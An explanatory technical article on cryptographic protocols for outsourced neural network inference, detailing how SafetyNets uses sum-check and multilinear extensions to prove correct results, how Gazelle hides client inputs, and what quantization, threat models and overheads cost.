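# Cryptographic integrity and privacy for neural network inference: SafetyNets, Gazelle and their costs

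## Outsourced inference and the two guarantees at stake

Neural network inference is the use of a trained network on a new input, for instance to label a picture or continue a text. Large networks need costly hardware, and their owners often keep them secret, so most users (the clients) send their data to a machine that somebody else runs (the server). The client normally has to trust the server to compute the answer correctly and not to misuse the data. Cryptographic protocols can replace this trust with a mathematical guarantee, and two early ones addressed correctness and privacy separately. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) describes a server that sends a short proof with its answers to show that it ran the agreed network. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) describes a server that classifies an image without seeing it. Neither protocol needs a trusted execution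 environment, a hardware-isolated region of a processor that can attest which code it runs.

### What the patient and the hospital stand to lose

Juvekar and colleagues give the example of a hospital with a network that recognises diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in images of the retina. The hospital wants to offer the network worldwide and charge for it. If it publishes the network, it can no longer charge, and the weights (the numbers the network learned in training) may reveal something about the patients whose data trained it. If it runs the network as an ordinary web service, users have to hand over their medical images, which the hospital may not even want because a data breach could make it liable.

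A patient who sends in her retinal image and is told she has no disease can't tell from the answer which network produced it. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that a cloud provider saves money by running a smaller, less accurate network than the one it promised, and that malware on the server may change results on purpose, for example to let an intruder past a face-recognition check. A protocol has *integrity* if the client accepts a wrong result only with negligible probability. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) require that, for any server and any input x, the probability that the client accepts a value other than F(x) is below t, where F is the agreed network. A result is therefore wrong only if it differs from F's output, so if F mistakes a diseased retina for a healthy one, even a perfect proof of integrity will certify the mistake.

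In 2017 the lazy provider was mostly a thought experiment. By 2025 the practice was called model substitution, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explained the provider's motive.

A provider can save memory and computing time by billing for a 405-billion-parameter model and secretly serving a 70-billion-parameter one, and the user sees only the text it returns. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of substitution among "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known language models without documenting where they get it. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers they tested. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test that compares a model's responses with those of known models, which is evidence of substitution but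 does not prove it.

Statistical audits of this kind also test a batch of requests, so even a successful one doesn't establish whether the patient's own result came from the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each returned text would be if the advertised model had written it. When a provider swapped the model on a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the swap with probability 0.69 or more in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate was 0.00.

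The client's other worry is that even a server that runs the right network and returns the right label can read her image. *Input privacy* means that the server learns nothing about the client's input beyond its size.

The hospital may want *model privacy*, which means that the client learns nothing about the network beyond the output and some explicitly stated leakage. The definition allows for leakage because a protocol may hide the network's weights but reveal part of its architecture (the number, size and type of its layers). Model privacy conflicts with the simplest way of checking a server's work, in which the client knows the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, can let the client check the work without learning the weights.

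### Semi-honest and malicious parties

Any such guarantee holds only against a certain kind of opponent. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A *malicious* party may deviate from it in any way.

SafetyNets has to assume a malicious server, because a server that follows the protocol never returns a wrong result. Gazelle assumes that client and server are both semi-honest. This is a large concession, because a provider that swaps in a network that needs less computation no longer follows the protocol. Gazelle's security argument does not cover that case, and the client cannot detect the swap. Dong, Weng and colleagues make this criticism of most private-inference schemes in *Fusion*.

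The semi-honest assumption can also fail on the client's side. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that, in several semi-honest protocols, a client who deviates from the protocol can extract the server's weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only the network's outputs. A service open to anyone can hardly ensure that all its clients follow the protocol. Semi-honest security is still the norm, however. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveyed 62 systems for private inference on Transformers, the architecture behind language models. Of these, 55 assume semi-honest parties, four allow for malicious ones, and three were unclear.

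### Linear and non-linear layers

A neural network alternates between two kinds of computation. The first takes place in linear layers, where each output is a weighted sum of inputs. A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs computes Wv + b, where v is the input vector, W is an m × n matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. This takes m · n multiplications. A convolution slides a small filter of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, which is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix whose entries are mostly zero.

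Neural networks have non-linear layers between the linear ones, because linear layers alone would be equivalent to a single matrix. The most common non-linear layer is ReLU, which replaces each negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Another is max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small window of the image.

On an ordinary processor, the linear layers take almost all the time. Tramèr and Boneh found that VGG16, a standard image classifier, spends about 1.5% of its computation on non-linear operations. Encryption changes these proportions so much that Das and colleagues describe an inverted cost profile.

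ReLU is hard to express in the arithmetic that SafetyNets and the linear part of Gazelle use. Both work in a *finite field*, the integers modulo a prime p, where the available operations are addition and multiplication. These are enough for a weighted sum, but computing ReLU requires checking whether a number is negative, and a finite field has no built-in notion of negative, since −1 is another name for p − 1. A polynomial that agrees with ReLU on the whole field would need a degree of at least (p + 1)/2, because ReLU is zero on slightly more than half of the field's elements and a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. For p = 2^61 − 1, one of the primes used in SafetyNets, that is 2^60, or about 10^18.

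Designers can change the network or the arithmetic. SafetyNets changes the network, replacing ReLU with squaring and max pooling with sum pooling. Gazelle keeps ReLU and max pooling but computes them bit by bit with Boolean circuits, which make comparisons easy. The size of these circuits grows linearly with the number of values, while the number of multiplications in a linear layer grows quadratically, which is why Gazelle uses different techniques for the two kinds of layer.

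Bit-by-bit computation is still slow and requires a lot of communication. In Gazelle's benchmarks, multiplying a 128 × 1024 matrix by an encrypted vector, which takes 131,072 multiplications of weights and inputs, took about 16 milliseconds. Computing 1,000 ReLUs took 201 milliseconds once the input had arrived and sent 1.68 megabytes over the network. Max pooling with 1,000 outputs took 426 milliseconds and sent 8.39 megabytes. Per operation, a ReLU took some 1,600 times as long as a multiplication. In proof systems too, according to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), ReLU and softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities) often account for most of the computation unless the designers use specialised techniques such as table lookups. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) identifies fitting real-valued arithmetic into a finite field as a second large source of overhead.

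### From decimal weights to field elements

Training produces weights such as 0.37, which computers store in floating-point format. A proof could reproduce floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding rules, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that this can increase proving time more than 1,200-fold. Designers therefore *quantize* the numbers, multiplying each by a fixed scale and rounding to an integer.

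With a scale of 2^8 = 256, the weight 0.37 becomes 95 and an input of 0.8 becomes 205. Their product is 19,475. Both factors were scaled, so dividing by 256² gives 0.297, close to the true 0.296. Negative integers take the upper half of the field, so −95 becomes p − 95. This encoding works as long as every value stays between −(p − 1)/2 and (p − 1)/2. A value outside this range wraps around to a different number, possibly with the opposite sign. Wrap-around also threatens integrity, because wrapped values satisfy the same equations as legitimate ones. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes the range checks that current proof systems add for this reason.

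The scale grows with every multiplication. One remedy is to divide it out after each layer, but a finite field has no integer division, so a proof system has to represent each division by a quotient and a remainder and check the remainder's range. SafetyNets doesn't rescale and lets the numbers grow. Ghodsi and colleagues tried several scales on handwritten digits with random backgrounds. Multiplying weights and inputs by 4 gave an error of 18.8% on the validation images. At 16, the error fell to 3.6%, and the largest value in the network was 1.3 × 10^15. At 64, the error stayed at 3.6%, but the largest value rose to 5.6 × 10^21, far beyond the limit of about 1.15 × 10^18 for p = 2^61 − 1, so they chose 16. These maxima come from observed data, and an unusual input might still exceed the limit.

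A larger prime allows a wider range of values but makes every operation slower. SafetyNets needed the larger prime 2^127 − 1 for two of its three tasks. Gazelle uses a prime of about 20 bits, which is large enough for its pixels and intermediate sums.

### The costs to count

A single figure for "overhead" says little about protocols like these, because the costs fall on different parties at different times.

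Client time and server time should be measured separately. In SafetyNets the client knows the weights and could run the network herself, so the protocol is worthwhile only if checking the proof takes her less time than running the network. A Gazelle client can't run the network herself because she doesn't have the weights. The client's device is also usually weaker than the server. In *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference*, Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues (2022) used a small embedded processor to represent the client's device, whereas earlier work had used server hardware for both sides. One step of a protocol descended from Gazelle took 200 seconds on the small processor and 11 seconds on the server.

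Traffic is the amount of data the parties exchange, and a round is one exchange of messages there and back. Rounds matter when the parties are far apart. Fifty rounds over a link with a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds add five seconds, even if the messages are short. Juvekar and colleagues ran both parties in the same Amazon data-centre zone, where this delay adds little time.

The *online phase* begins when the input arrives, and the *offline phase* covers what the parties can do before that. In Gazelle, the parties have to repeat the offline phase for every classification. One-time setup, such as Gazelle's preparation of the weight matrices, happens once per network and serves all clients. Garimella and colleagues measured both phases for one small image and ResNet-18, a mid-sized classifier. The online phase took 243 seconds and the offline phase took 1,809, or 88% of the total. The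 client also had to store 41 gigabytes of prepared material that could be used only once. With one request every half hour, the preparation could not keep up, and each user waited for both phases and for the queue.

Batching can also make a result look better than it is. SafetyNets spreads its overhead over hundreds or thousands of inputs, which suits a company with a large archive better than a patient with one image. Published figures mix all these conventions so much that when Das and colleagues compared their 62 systems in pairs, they found only one directly comparable pair among 1,891, and one system in that pair was a reimplementation of the other.

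Tramèr and Boneh rated SafetyNets and Gazelle by the guarantees each provides. The table gives the same ratings, together with the type of opponent.

| | SafetyNets | Gazelle |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the input | The client, who also shows it to the server | The client alone; the server learns only its size |
| Who knows the weights | Client and server | The server alone |
| Integrity | Yes, against a malicious server | No |
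| Input privacy | No | Yes, against a semi-honest server |
| Model privacy | No | Yes, against a semi-honest client, except for the number and sizes of the layers |

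## How SafetyNets proves that a network was run correctly

SafetyNets is an interactive proof between a server (the prover) and a client (the verifier). The server sends a result, the client replies with random numbers, and the server must answer each one consistently with everything it has sent before. A server that computed the result correctly can always do this, but one that didn't will almost certainly fail, however much computing power it has. This guarantee comes from counting the zeros of polynomials and doesn't depend on any unproven cryptographic assumption.

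The client knows the network's weights but checks the output without running the network again. She reduces a claim about hundreds of thousands of output values to a claim about one number, then traces that number back through the layers until it depends only on the input, which she has. Each step back uses the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992.

### The sum-check protocol

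Let g be a polynomial in n variables over a finite field with p elements. The server claims that the sum of g(x1, …, xn) over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1 is H. The sum has 2^n terms, which is about a billion for n = 30. Sum-check lets the client verify this claim in n short rounds, followed by an evaluation of g at a single point.

In round 1 the server leaves x1 free and adds up over all the other variables. This gives a polynomial in one variable,

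h1(x1) = Σ g(x1, x2, …, xn), summed over x2, …, xn in {0, 1},

and the server sends its coefficients. The client checks that h1(0) + h1(1) = H and that the degree of h1 is no higher than the degree of g in x1. She then picks a random field element r1, computes h1(r1) and sends r1 to the server. The server now has to defend a new claim, that g(r1, x2, …, xn) adds up to h1(r1) over the remaining variables. This sum has half as many terms.

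Each later round repeats this for the next variable. In round j the server sends a polynomial hj, and the client checks that hj(0) + hj(1) equals the previous round's polynomial evaluated at that round's random number. She then fixes xj at a new random number rj. After n rounds every variable is fixed, so the client computes g(r1, …, rn) herself and checks that it equals hn(rn).

For example, take g(x1, x2) = x1²x2 + 2x1 + 3x2 modulo 97. Its values at the four 0/1 points are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so their sum H is 11. The server sends h1(x1) = x1² + 4x1 + 3, and the client checks that h1(0) + h1(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. She picks r1 = 5 and computes h1(5) = 48. The server sends h2(x2) = 28x2 + 10, and she checks that h2(0) + h2(1) = 10 + 38 = 48. She picks r2 = 4 and computes h2(4) = 122, which is 25 modulo 97. She then evaluates g(5, 4) herself and also gets 25, so she accepts. This saves her no work with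 four terms, but with 2^30 terms she would need only 30 such rounds.

Suppose H is wrong. The correct h1 would fail the first check, so the server has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d zeros. The two polynomials therefore agree at the random point r1 with probability at most d/p. If they don't agree there, the server has another false claim to defend in the next round, where the same bound applies. Over n rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most nd/p, the *soundness error* that Ghodsi and colleagues give for sum-check.

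This argument depends on the order of the messages. A server that knew r1 before choosing its polynomial could pick a false one that agrees with the correct one at r1. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of proof for Transformers, requires each challenge to be unpredictable when the server fixes the message that the challenge tests.

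The proof fits on a page, but writing a version that a computer can check takes much more work. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes such a version in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. It required a new and more detailed proof on paper first. The paper covers both soundness and completeness (an honest server always convinces the client) and leaves the layered protocols built on sum-check for future work.

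### Multilinear extensions

A neural network holds its weights and activations in tables of numbers, while sum-check works on polynomials. SafetyNets therefore represents each table by its *multilinear extension*, the unique polynomial of degree one in each variable that agrees with the table at all 0/1 points.

The matrix W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] has two rows and two columns, so one bit t can number the rows and one bit u the columns. Its extension is

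W̃(t, u) = 1·(1−t)(1−u) + 2·(1−t)u + 3·t(1−u) + 4·tu,

which simplifies to 1 + 2t + u. Setting t and u to 0 or 1 makes three of the four products vanish and leaves the right entry. The formula also has values elsewhere. W̃(10, 7) is 28, for instance, although the matrix has no row 10 or column 7. A larger table works the same way and needs one variable for each bit of its row and column numbers. A table with 2,000 rows and 2,048 columns needs 11 + 11 = 22 variables, after padding the rows with zeros up to the next power of two.

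The extension's values outside the table reveal cheating. If the server changes even one entry, the extension of the altered table differs from the correct one by a non-zero polynomial. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a non-zero polynomial is zero at a random point with probability at most its total degree divided by p. A multilinear polynomial's total degree is at most its number of variables, so two different tables have different extensions at almost every point.

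Comparing extensions at a random point is much more likely to catch an error than recomputing one entry chosen at random. For a batch of 2,048 recordings, SafetyNets' speech network outputs a table of 183 × 2,048 = 374,784 numbers. If one number has been altered, a client who recomputes a single entry has a 1 in 374,784 chance of catching it. If she compares extensions instead, with p = 2^61 − 1, her chance of missing it is at most 19/p, or about 8 in 10^18.

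The client has to go through the whole table to evaluate an extension at one point. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) describes two known ways to do this for a table of N entries. One takes time and memory proportional to N. The other takes time proportional to N log N, but it keeps only about log N numbers in memory and can read the entries in any order, for example while the client is uploading them.

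### The GKR protocol for layered circuits

Sum-check was first used in complexity theory, where the running time of the prover (here, the server) didn't matter. The MIT lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026) state that the prover in Shamir's 1992 proof needs at least 2^(S log T) steps for a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory. For 1,000 steps and 100 bits of memory, that is about 2^1000. A practical protocol has to be "doubly efficient", with a fast client and a server that does little more work than the computation itself requires.

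In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a protocol, now known as GKR, that keeps the server's work polynomial in the size of the computation. It applies to arithmetic circuits, which consist of gates that each add or multiply two field elements. The gates form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before it. Two tables describe the wiring. The entry add(a, b, c) is 1 if gate a adds the values of gates b and c and 0 otherwise, and mult(a, b, c) does the same for multiplication. If V is the table of values in one layer and V′ the table for the layer that feeds it, then

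V(a) = Σ [add(a, b, c) · (V′(b) + V′(c)) + mult(a, b, c) · V′(b) · V′(c)],

summed over all pairs of gates b and c. For any given gate only one pair contributes. The point of writing it this way is that the value of a gate is now a sum over 0/1 variables, so sum-check applies once extensions replace the tables.

The protocol starts at the output. The server sends the output values, and the client evaluates their extension at a random point. Sum-check turns the claim about that number into claims about the extension of V′ at two random points. The number of claims would double at every layer, so the client merges the two into one. She draws a straight line through the two points, and the server sends a polynomial for the extension of V′ along that line. She checks that the polynomial has the claimed values at the two points, picks a random place on the line, and carries only the claim at that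 place into the next layer. When she reaches the input, she checks the last claim by evaluating the input's extension herself, without having seen the values in the layers between.

A naive implementation would take the server time proportional to the cube of the number of gates, S. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S. For circuits of a few million gates, the logarithmic factor still made the server more than ten times slower. Thaler removed this factor for circuits with sufficiently regular wiring. His server ran at least 200 times faster than the earlier implementation and took less than ten times as long as a program that only evaluates the circuit.

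### Thaler's protocol for matrix products

Even a tenfold slowdown is a lot for a cloud provider, and memory is a bigger problem. A circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices has n³ multiplication gates, and the server may have to store the value of each. In a hidden layer of the speech network, applying a 2,000 × 2,000 weight matrix to 2,048 recordings takes 8.2 billion multiplications. Storing the products at 16 bytes each would take 131 gigabytes.

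Thaler's paper also contains a separate protocol for matrix products that needs no circuit. If D = AB, each entry of D is already a sum, D(i, j) = Σ A(i, k) · B(k, j). Thaler showed that the same equation holds for the extensions at every point (u, v) of the field:

D̃(u, v) = Σ Ã(u, k) · B̃(k, v), summed over k written as a string of bits.

Both sides have degree one in every coordinate of u and v, and they agree at the 0/1 points by the definition of matrix multiplication. A table has only one multilinear extension, so they agree everywhere.

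The client evaluates D̃ at a random point and runs one sum-check on the right-hand side. The sum-check takes log n rounds (all logarithms here are base 2), and every round polynomial has degree two because it is a product of two multilinear factors. At the end the client needs one value of Ã and one of B̃.

The server can compute D with any algorithm and hardware, and the proof adds work proportional only to n². In Thaler's test with two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the multiplication took 2.17 seconds with ordinary integers, the proof took the server another 0.03 seconds, and the client checked it in 0.67 seconds. With 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the three times were 18.23, 0.13 and 2.89 seconds. Checking was therefore about three times as fast as multiplying for the smaller matrices and six times as fast for the larger ones. Freivalds' check, a simpler test from the 1970s, adds no more work for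 the server, but in a chain of products the server would have to send every intermediate matrix. Thaler's protocol can instead pass a claim about one number from each product back to the one before it.

### One product modulo 97

We can show every step with a layer that has two inputs, two outputs and a batch of one. Let W be the matrix above, with W̃(t, u) = 1 + 2t + u, and let the input be y = (5, 6). With all arithmetic modulo 97, the correct result is z = Wy = (17, 39).

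The server sends (17, 39). The client forms the extension Z̃(q) = 17 + 22q, picks q = 10 at random and gets 237, which is 43 modulo 97. The server now has to show that

43 = W̃(10, 0) · Ỹ(0) + W̃(10, 1) · Ỹ(1).

There is only one variable, so there is only one round. With W̃(10, x) = 21 + x and Ỹ(x) = 5 + x, the round polynomial is h(x) = (21 + x)(5 + x) = 105 + 26x + x². The client adds h(0) = 105 and h(1) = 132 and again gets 237, which is 43 modulo 97. She then picks the challenge 7 and computes h(7) = 336, which is 45 modulo 97. She also evaluates W̃(10, 7) = 28 and Ỹ(7) = 12 herself. Their product is also 336, so she accepts.

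Suppose the server claims (17, 40). The extension of this false result is 17 + 23q, which differs from the true one by q. The two agree only at q = 0, so the client has a 1/97 chance of picking the point where it cannot detect the false claim. At q = 10, the false extension gives 53 instead of 43.

If the server then sends the correct polynomial, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 43 and the client rejects at once. To pass this check, the server must add a polynomial that makes up the missing 10, such as x² + 9x, which is 0 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1. The resulting false polynomial, 105 + 35x + 2x², passes, but it agrees with the correct one only where x² + 9x is zero modulo 97, at x = 0 and x = 88. The client's challenge is 7, so her final comparison fails.

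| | Honest server | Cheating server |
|---|---|---|
| Result sent | (17, 39) | (17, 40) |
| Value of its extension at q = 10 | 43 | 53 |
| Round polynomial h(x) | 105 + 26x + x² | 105 + 35x + 2x² |
| h(0) + h(1) | 43 | 53 |
| h(7) | 45 | 60 |
| The client's own W̃(10, 7) · Ỹ(7) | 45 | 45 |
| Outcome | The client accepts | The client rejects |

A false polynomial of degree two can agree with the correct one at no more than two points, so this is the server's best strategy. It succeeds with probability 1/97 + (96/97) · (2/97), or about 3.1%. With p = 2^61 − 1 instead of 97, it would succeed about once in 8 × 10^17 attempts.

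The client caught the server here because she knew y and could compute Ỹ(7) = 12. In a deeper network, y would be the output of a hidden layer, which she never sees, so she would have to ask the server for Ỹ(7). The cheating server could answer 16, because 28 × 16 = 448 ≡ 60 (mod 97), which matches its false polynomial. The comparison would pass, but the server would be committed to a false claim about the layer below.

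### From the output back to the input

The speech network of Ghodsi and colleagues takes 1,845 numbers per recording, passes them through three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each and produces 183 outputs. The server processes recordings in batches, so each layer's activations form a matrix with one column per recording. For a batch of 2,048 recordings, the matrix for each hidden layer is 2,000 × 2,048.

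The hidden layers use squaring, but the last layer uses softmax, which cannot be expressed in field arithmetic. The server therefore sends the softmax's inputs (the last layer's *pre-activation values*), and the client applies the softmax herself. The table of these values is the same size as the finished output, so sending it instead adds no traffic.

Call the pre-activation table Z, the last layer's weights W and the activations that enter the layer Y. The client picks a random row point q and a random column point r and evaluates Z̃(q, r). The server must now prove equation 6 of the paper, which is Thaler's identity applied to Z = WY:

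Z̃(q, r) = Σ W̃(q, j) · Ỹ(j, r), summed over the neurons j that feed the layer.

After 11 rounds of sum-check, the challenges form a random point s, and the claim depends on the weight value W̃(q, s) and the activation value Ỹ(s, r). The client computes the weight value herself and gets the activation value from the server. She checks that their product matches the last round polynomial, but she still has to verify the activation value.

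Y is the output of a squaring layer, so each entry is the square of the corresponding entry in an earlier pre-activation table, Z′. Ỹ(s, r) is the square of Z̃′(s, r) only at the 0/1 points, because squaring doubles the degree and the squared extension is no longer multilinear. Suppose the next layer squares the vector (17, 39) from the example, which gives (95, 66) modulo 97. At 10, the extension of the squared vector is 96, but the extension of the original vector is 43, whose square is 6 modulo 97.

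Equation 7 gets around this with a sum that uses the values of Z̃′ at the 0/1 points, where squaring is exact:

Ỹ(s, r) = Σ Ĩ(s, j) · Ĩ(r, k) · Z̃′(j, k)², summed over all neurons j and all recordings k.

Here Ĩ is the extension of the identity matrix, the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If s and r are 0/1 points, the two factors select the entry with j = s and k = r. At other points, they weight the squared entries as the multilinear extension requires. Thaler proved the general version, which works for any polynomial that matches the table at the 0/1 points.

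In the small example there is one variable, and Ĩ(10, x) = 19x − 9. The round polynomial is (19x − 9)(17 + 22x)², which reduces to 18 + 20x + 59x² + 78x³ modulo 97. Its values at 0 and 1 are 18 and 78, which add up to 96 as they should. If the client's challenge is 4, the polynomial gives 20. She computes Ĩ(10, 4) = 67, the server states that the pre-activation extension at 4 is 8, and she confirms that 67 × 8² is 20 modulo 97. She still has to check that the extension equals 8 at the point 4, which is the kind of claim that equation 6 handles.

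The protocol therefore alternates between equation 6, which reduces a claim about pre-activation values to one about the activations that produced them, and equation 7, which reduces that to a claim about the previous layer's pre-activation values. Each step leaves only one claim that the client cannot check, so she doesn't need to merge claims along a line as in GKR. After the speech network's four matrix products and three squaring layers, the remaining claim is about the extension of the input at one random point. The client has the input, so she evaluates the extension at that point and accepts if the values match. If any check fails, she rejects the whole batch, without learning which recording had the wrong result.

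Convolutional layers need no separate protocol, because they are matrix products too. Ghodsi and colleagues also fold sum pooling, which adds the values in each small window of an image, into the next layer's matrix. They run a further sum-check for biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. It seems the client could avoid this sum-check by subtracting the bias's extension at q from the claim, since the extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions.

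Each round of equation 6 takes four field elements, three for the coefficients of a quadratic polynomial and one for the challenge. Each round of equation 7 takes five, because its polynomials are cubic. The speech network without biases needs 44 rounds of the first kind and 66 of the second, or 506 field elements in all. At 16 bytes each, they come to 8,096 bytes, in line with the less than 8 kilobytes that Ghodsi and colleagues report. Sending the activations of just one hidden layer would take 65 megabytes. However, the 110 rounds add 11 seconds over a connection with a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds. Non-interactive versions avoid this delay by deriving the challenges from a hash of the earlier messages.

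The client's largest task is usually computing W̃(q, s), which requires going through every weight of the layer once. This is about as much work as running the layer on a single input, but she does it only once per batch, so the saving comes entirely from the batch size. Liang and colleagues replace this step with a polynomial commitment, a short binding digest of the weight table. A registrar publishes the commitment before any request arrives, and the server then proves the value of W̃ at the client's random point. In their implementation, the proof takes 32 + 48m bytes for a table with m variables, or about 1.1 kilobytes for a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix. This requires a trusted registrar and a setup whose secret numbers somebody must erase, and the guarantee holds only against servers with limited computing power.

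### The chance that a wrong result gets through

Lemma 3.1 of the SafetyNets paper bounds the soundness error of the whole protocol by

3b · (n0 + n1 + … + nL) / p,

where b is the batch size, n0 is the number of inputs per recording and n1 to nL are the sizes of the L layers. The bound adds up the chances of an unlucky challenge at each step. The client may pick a point where the false output table and the true one have the same extension, for which Ghodsi and colleagues allow b · nL/p. They add 2n/p for the matrix product of a layer with n inputs and 3b · n/p for a squaring layer with n neurons. The factors 2 and 3 are the degrees of the round polynomials. Rounding every term up to 3b · n/p gives the lemma.

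For the speech network with a batch of 2,048, the layer sizes add up to 8,028 and the numerator is about 49 million. With p = 2^61 − 1, the bound is about 2^−35, or one chance in 47 billion.

The true error is much smaller, because the probabilities depend on the number of variables, which grows with the logarithm of a table's size, while the lemma uses the size itself. For example, Thaler gives 2 log n/p for the output check of an n × n matrix product. The right-hand column below shows the result of counting variables this way for every step of the speech network.

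| Where a false claim can slip through | Numerator with the paper's terms | Numerator when counting variables |
|---|---|---|
| Output table at a random point | 374,784 | 19 |
| Four matrix products | 15,690 | 88 |
| Three squaring layers | 36,864,000 | 198 |
| Total | 37,254,474 | 305 |
| Error with p = 2^61 − 1 | about 2^−36 | about 2^−53 |

With the larger prime 2^127 − 1, which the speech network in fact used, even the lemma's loose bound falls to about 2^−101.

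These probabilities apply to one attempt on one batch. In the interactive protocol, a failed attempt reveals to the client that the server cheated, so the server can hardly keep trying until one passes. If the server instead derives the challenges from a hash, it can test as many false proofs as it likes in private and send only one that passes, so an error probability of 2^−35 would be far too large.

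## What SafetyNets costs and which networks it can handle

Ghodsi and colleagues measured SafetyNets on a laptop processor, an Intel Core i7-4600U running at 2.1 GHz. On the speech network, with batches of 256 to 2,048 recordings, the client could check a proof 8 to 82 times faster than she could run the network herself, and producing the proof added about 5% to the server's running time. Both figures depend heavily on the batch size and apply to a kind of network that few people train.

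### Three tasks and two networks

Two of the tasks use handwritten digits. MNIST, the standard collection, has 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. MNIST-Back-Rand puts random backgrounds behind the digits and has only 10,000 training images. Both tasks use the same network design, which has two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, each followed by squaring and 2 × 2 sum pooling, and a fully connected layer with softmax at the end. The third task, TIMIT, is speech recognition. Each input is a short frame of sound with the seven frames before it and the seven after it, and the network identifies the speech sound. The training data come from 462 speakers and the test data from 24 others.

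To see how much squaring reduces accuracy, Ghodsi and colleagues also trained each network with ReLU. The error curves were close on all three tasks. The squaring networks seemed to learn faster, possibly because squaring produces larger gradients (the values used to adjust the weights during training), but training them worked only with a cap on gradient size.

After rounding to integers, the networks misclassified 0.63% of the MNIST test images, 4.67% of the MNIST-Back-Rand images and 25.7% of the TIMIT frames. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 75.22% on TIMIT, or an error of 24.78%, which is probably the figure before rounding. The abstract also calls the results state of the art, which is generous because the paper cites lower errors for other networks. Networks with Maxout had an error of 0.45% on MNIST, but SafetyNets can't support Maxout because it takes maxima. A group of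 nine networks whose outputs are averaged had an error of 18.5% on TIMIT. Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that the server could prove each of the nine separately and leave the averaging to the client.

### Where the time and traffic go

The paper gives cost formulas for each kind of layer. The table applies them to a hidden layer of the speech network, with n = 2,000 neurons and a batch of b = 2,048. The time formulas leave out constant factors.

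| | Matrix product | Squaring layer |
|---|---|---|
| Running the layer | n²b, or 8.2 billion multiplications | bn, or 4.1 million |
| Server's extra work for the proof | n(n + b), or 8.1 million steps | bn, or 4.1 million |
| Client's check | n², or 4 million steps | log(bn), or 22 |
| Field elements exchanged | 4 log n, or 44 | 5 log(bn), or 110 |

By these counts, the proof should add less than 0.2% to the server's work on the whole network. The measured overhead is 5%, so a step of the proof takes far longer than one of the network's own multiplications. The overhead is still small because the layers are wide. Each neuron in a hidden layer performs 2,000 multiplications per recording, and the proof adds only a few steps per neuron. An output of the digit network's first convolution takes just 25 multiplications, so the relative overhead there should be much higher, but Ghodsi and colleagues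 give no server times for that network.

The 5% is also relative to a program that runs the network in the same field arithmetic, which is slower than ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

Proof traffic grows slowly with batch size. The speech network needs 506 field elements for a batch of 2,048 recordings. Doubling the batch would add five elements for each of the three squaring layers, or 240 bytes in all, and a single recording would still need 341 elements, or about 5.5 kilobytes. The inputs and outputs of the full batch contain more than four million numbers, so even at one byte per number the proof would add only 0.2% to the traffic. The paper gives a bound of 2%.

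SafetyNets saves the client no time on a batch of one. To check the server's result, she has to make a pass over all the network's weights, which takes as long for one recording as for 2,048. The speech network has 1,845 × 2,000 + 2 × 2,000² + 2,000 × 183 weights, or about 12 million, and running it herself on one recording would also take one pass over them.

The measurements suggest that a client with fewer than about 25 recordings would save time by running the network herself instead of checking a proof. If the 8-fold saving is for the batch of 256, as the formulas imply, checking a proof takes as long as running the network on 32 recordings. The 82-fold saving for a batch of 2,048 gives a similar figure of 25. With a network like this one, a patient with one retinal image would therefore spend about 25 to 30 times as long checking the proof as running the network herself.

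### How squaring fills the field

Because SafetyNets never rescales, squaring makes its numbers grow quickly. If the designer multiplies the inputs by α and the weights by β before rounding, the first layer's sums carry a factor of αβ, which squaring turns into α²β². The second layer's weights raise it to α²β³, the next squaring to α⁴β⁶, and the third layer's weights to α⁴β⁷. Every further layer squares the factor and multiplies it by β.

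| Layers with weights | Factor on the final values | With α = β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | α²β³ | 2^20 |
| 3 (the digit network) | α⁴β⁷ | 2^44 |
| 4 (the speech network) | α⁸β¹⁵ | 2^92 |
| 5 | α¹⁶β³¹ | 2^188 |

The prime 2^61 − 1 allows values up to about 2^60, and 2^127 − 1 allows values up to about 2^126. At a scale of 16, a fourth layer requires the larger prime, and a fifth produces values too large for either. Lowering both scales to 4 would make five layers fit, but that setting was too coarse even for the digit network.

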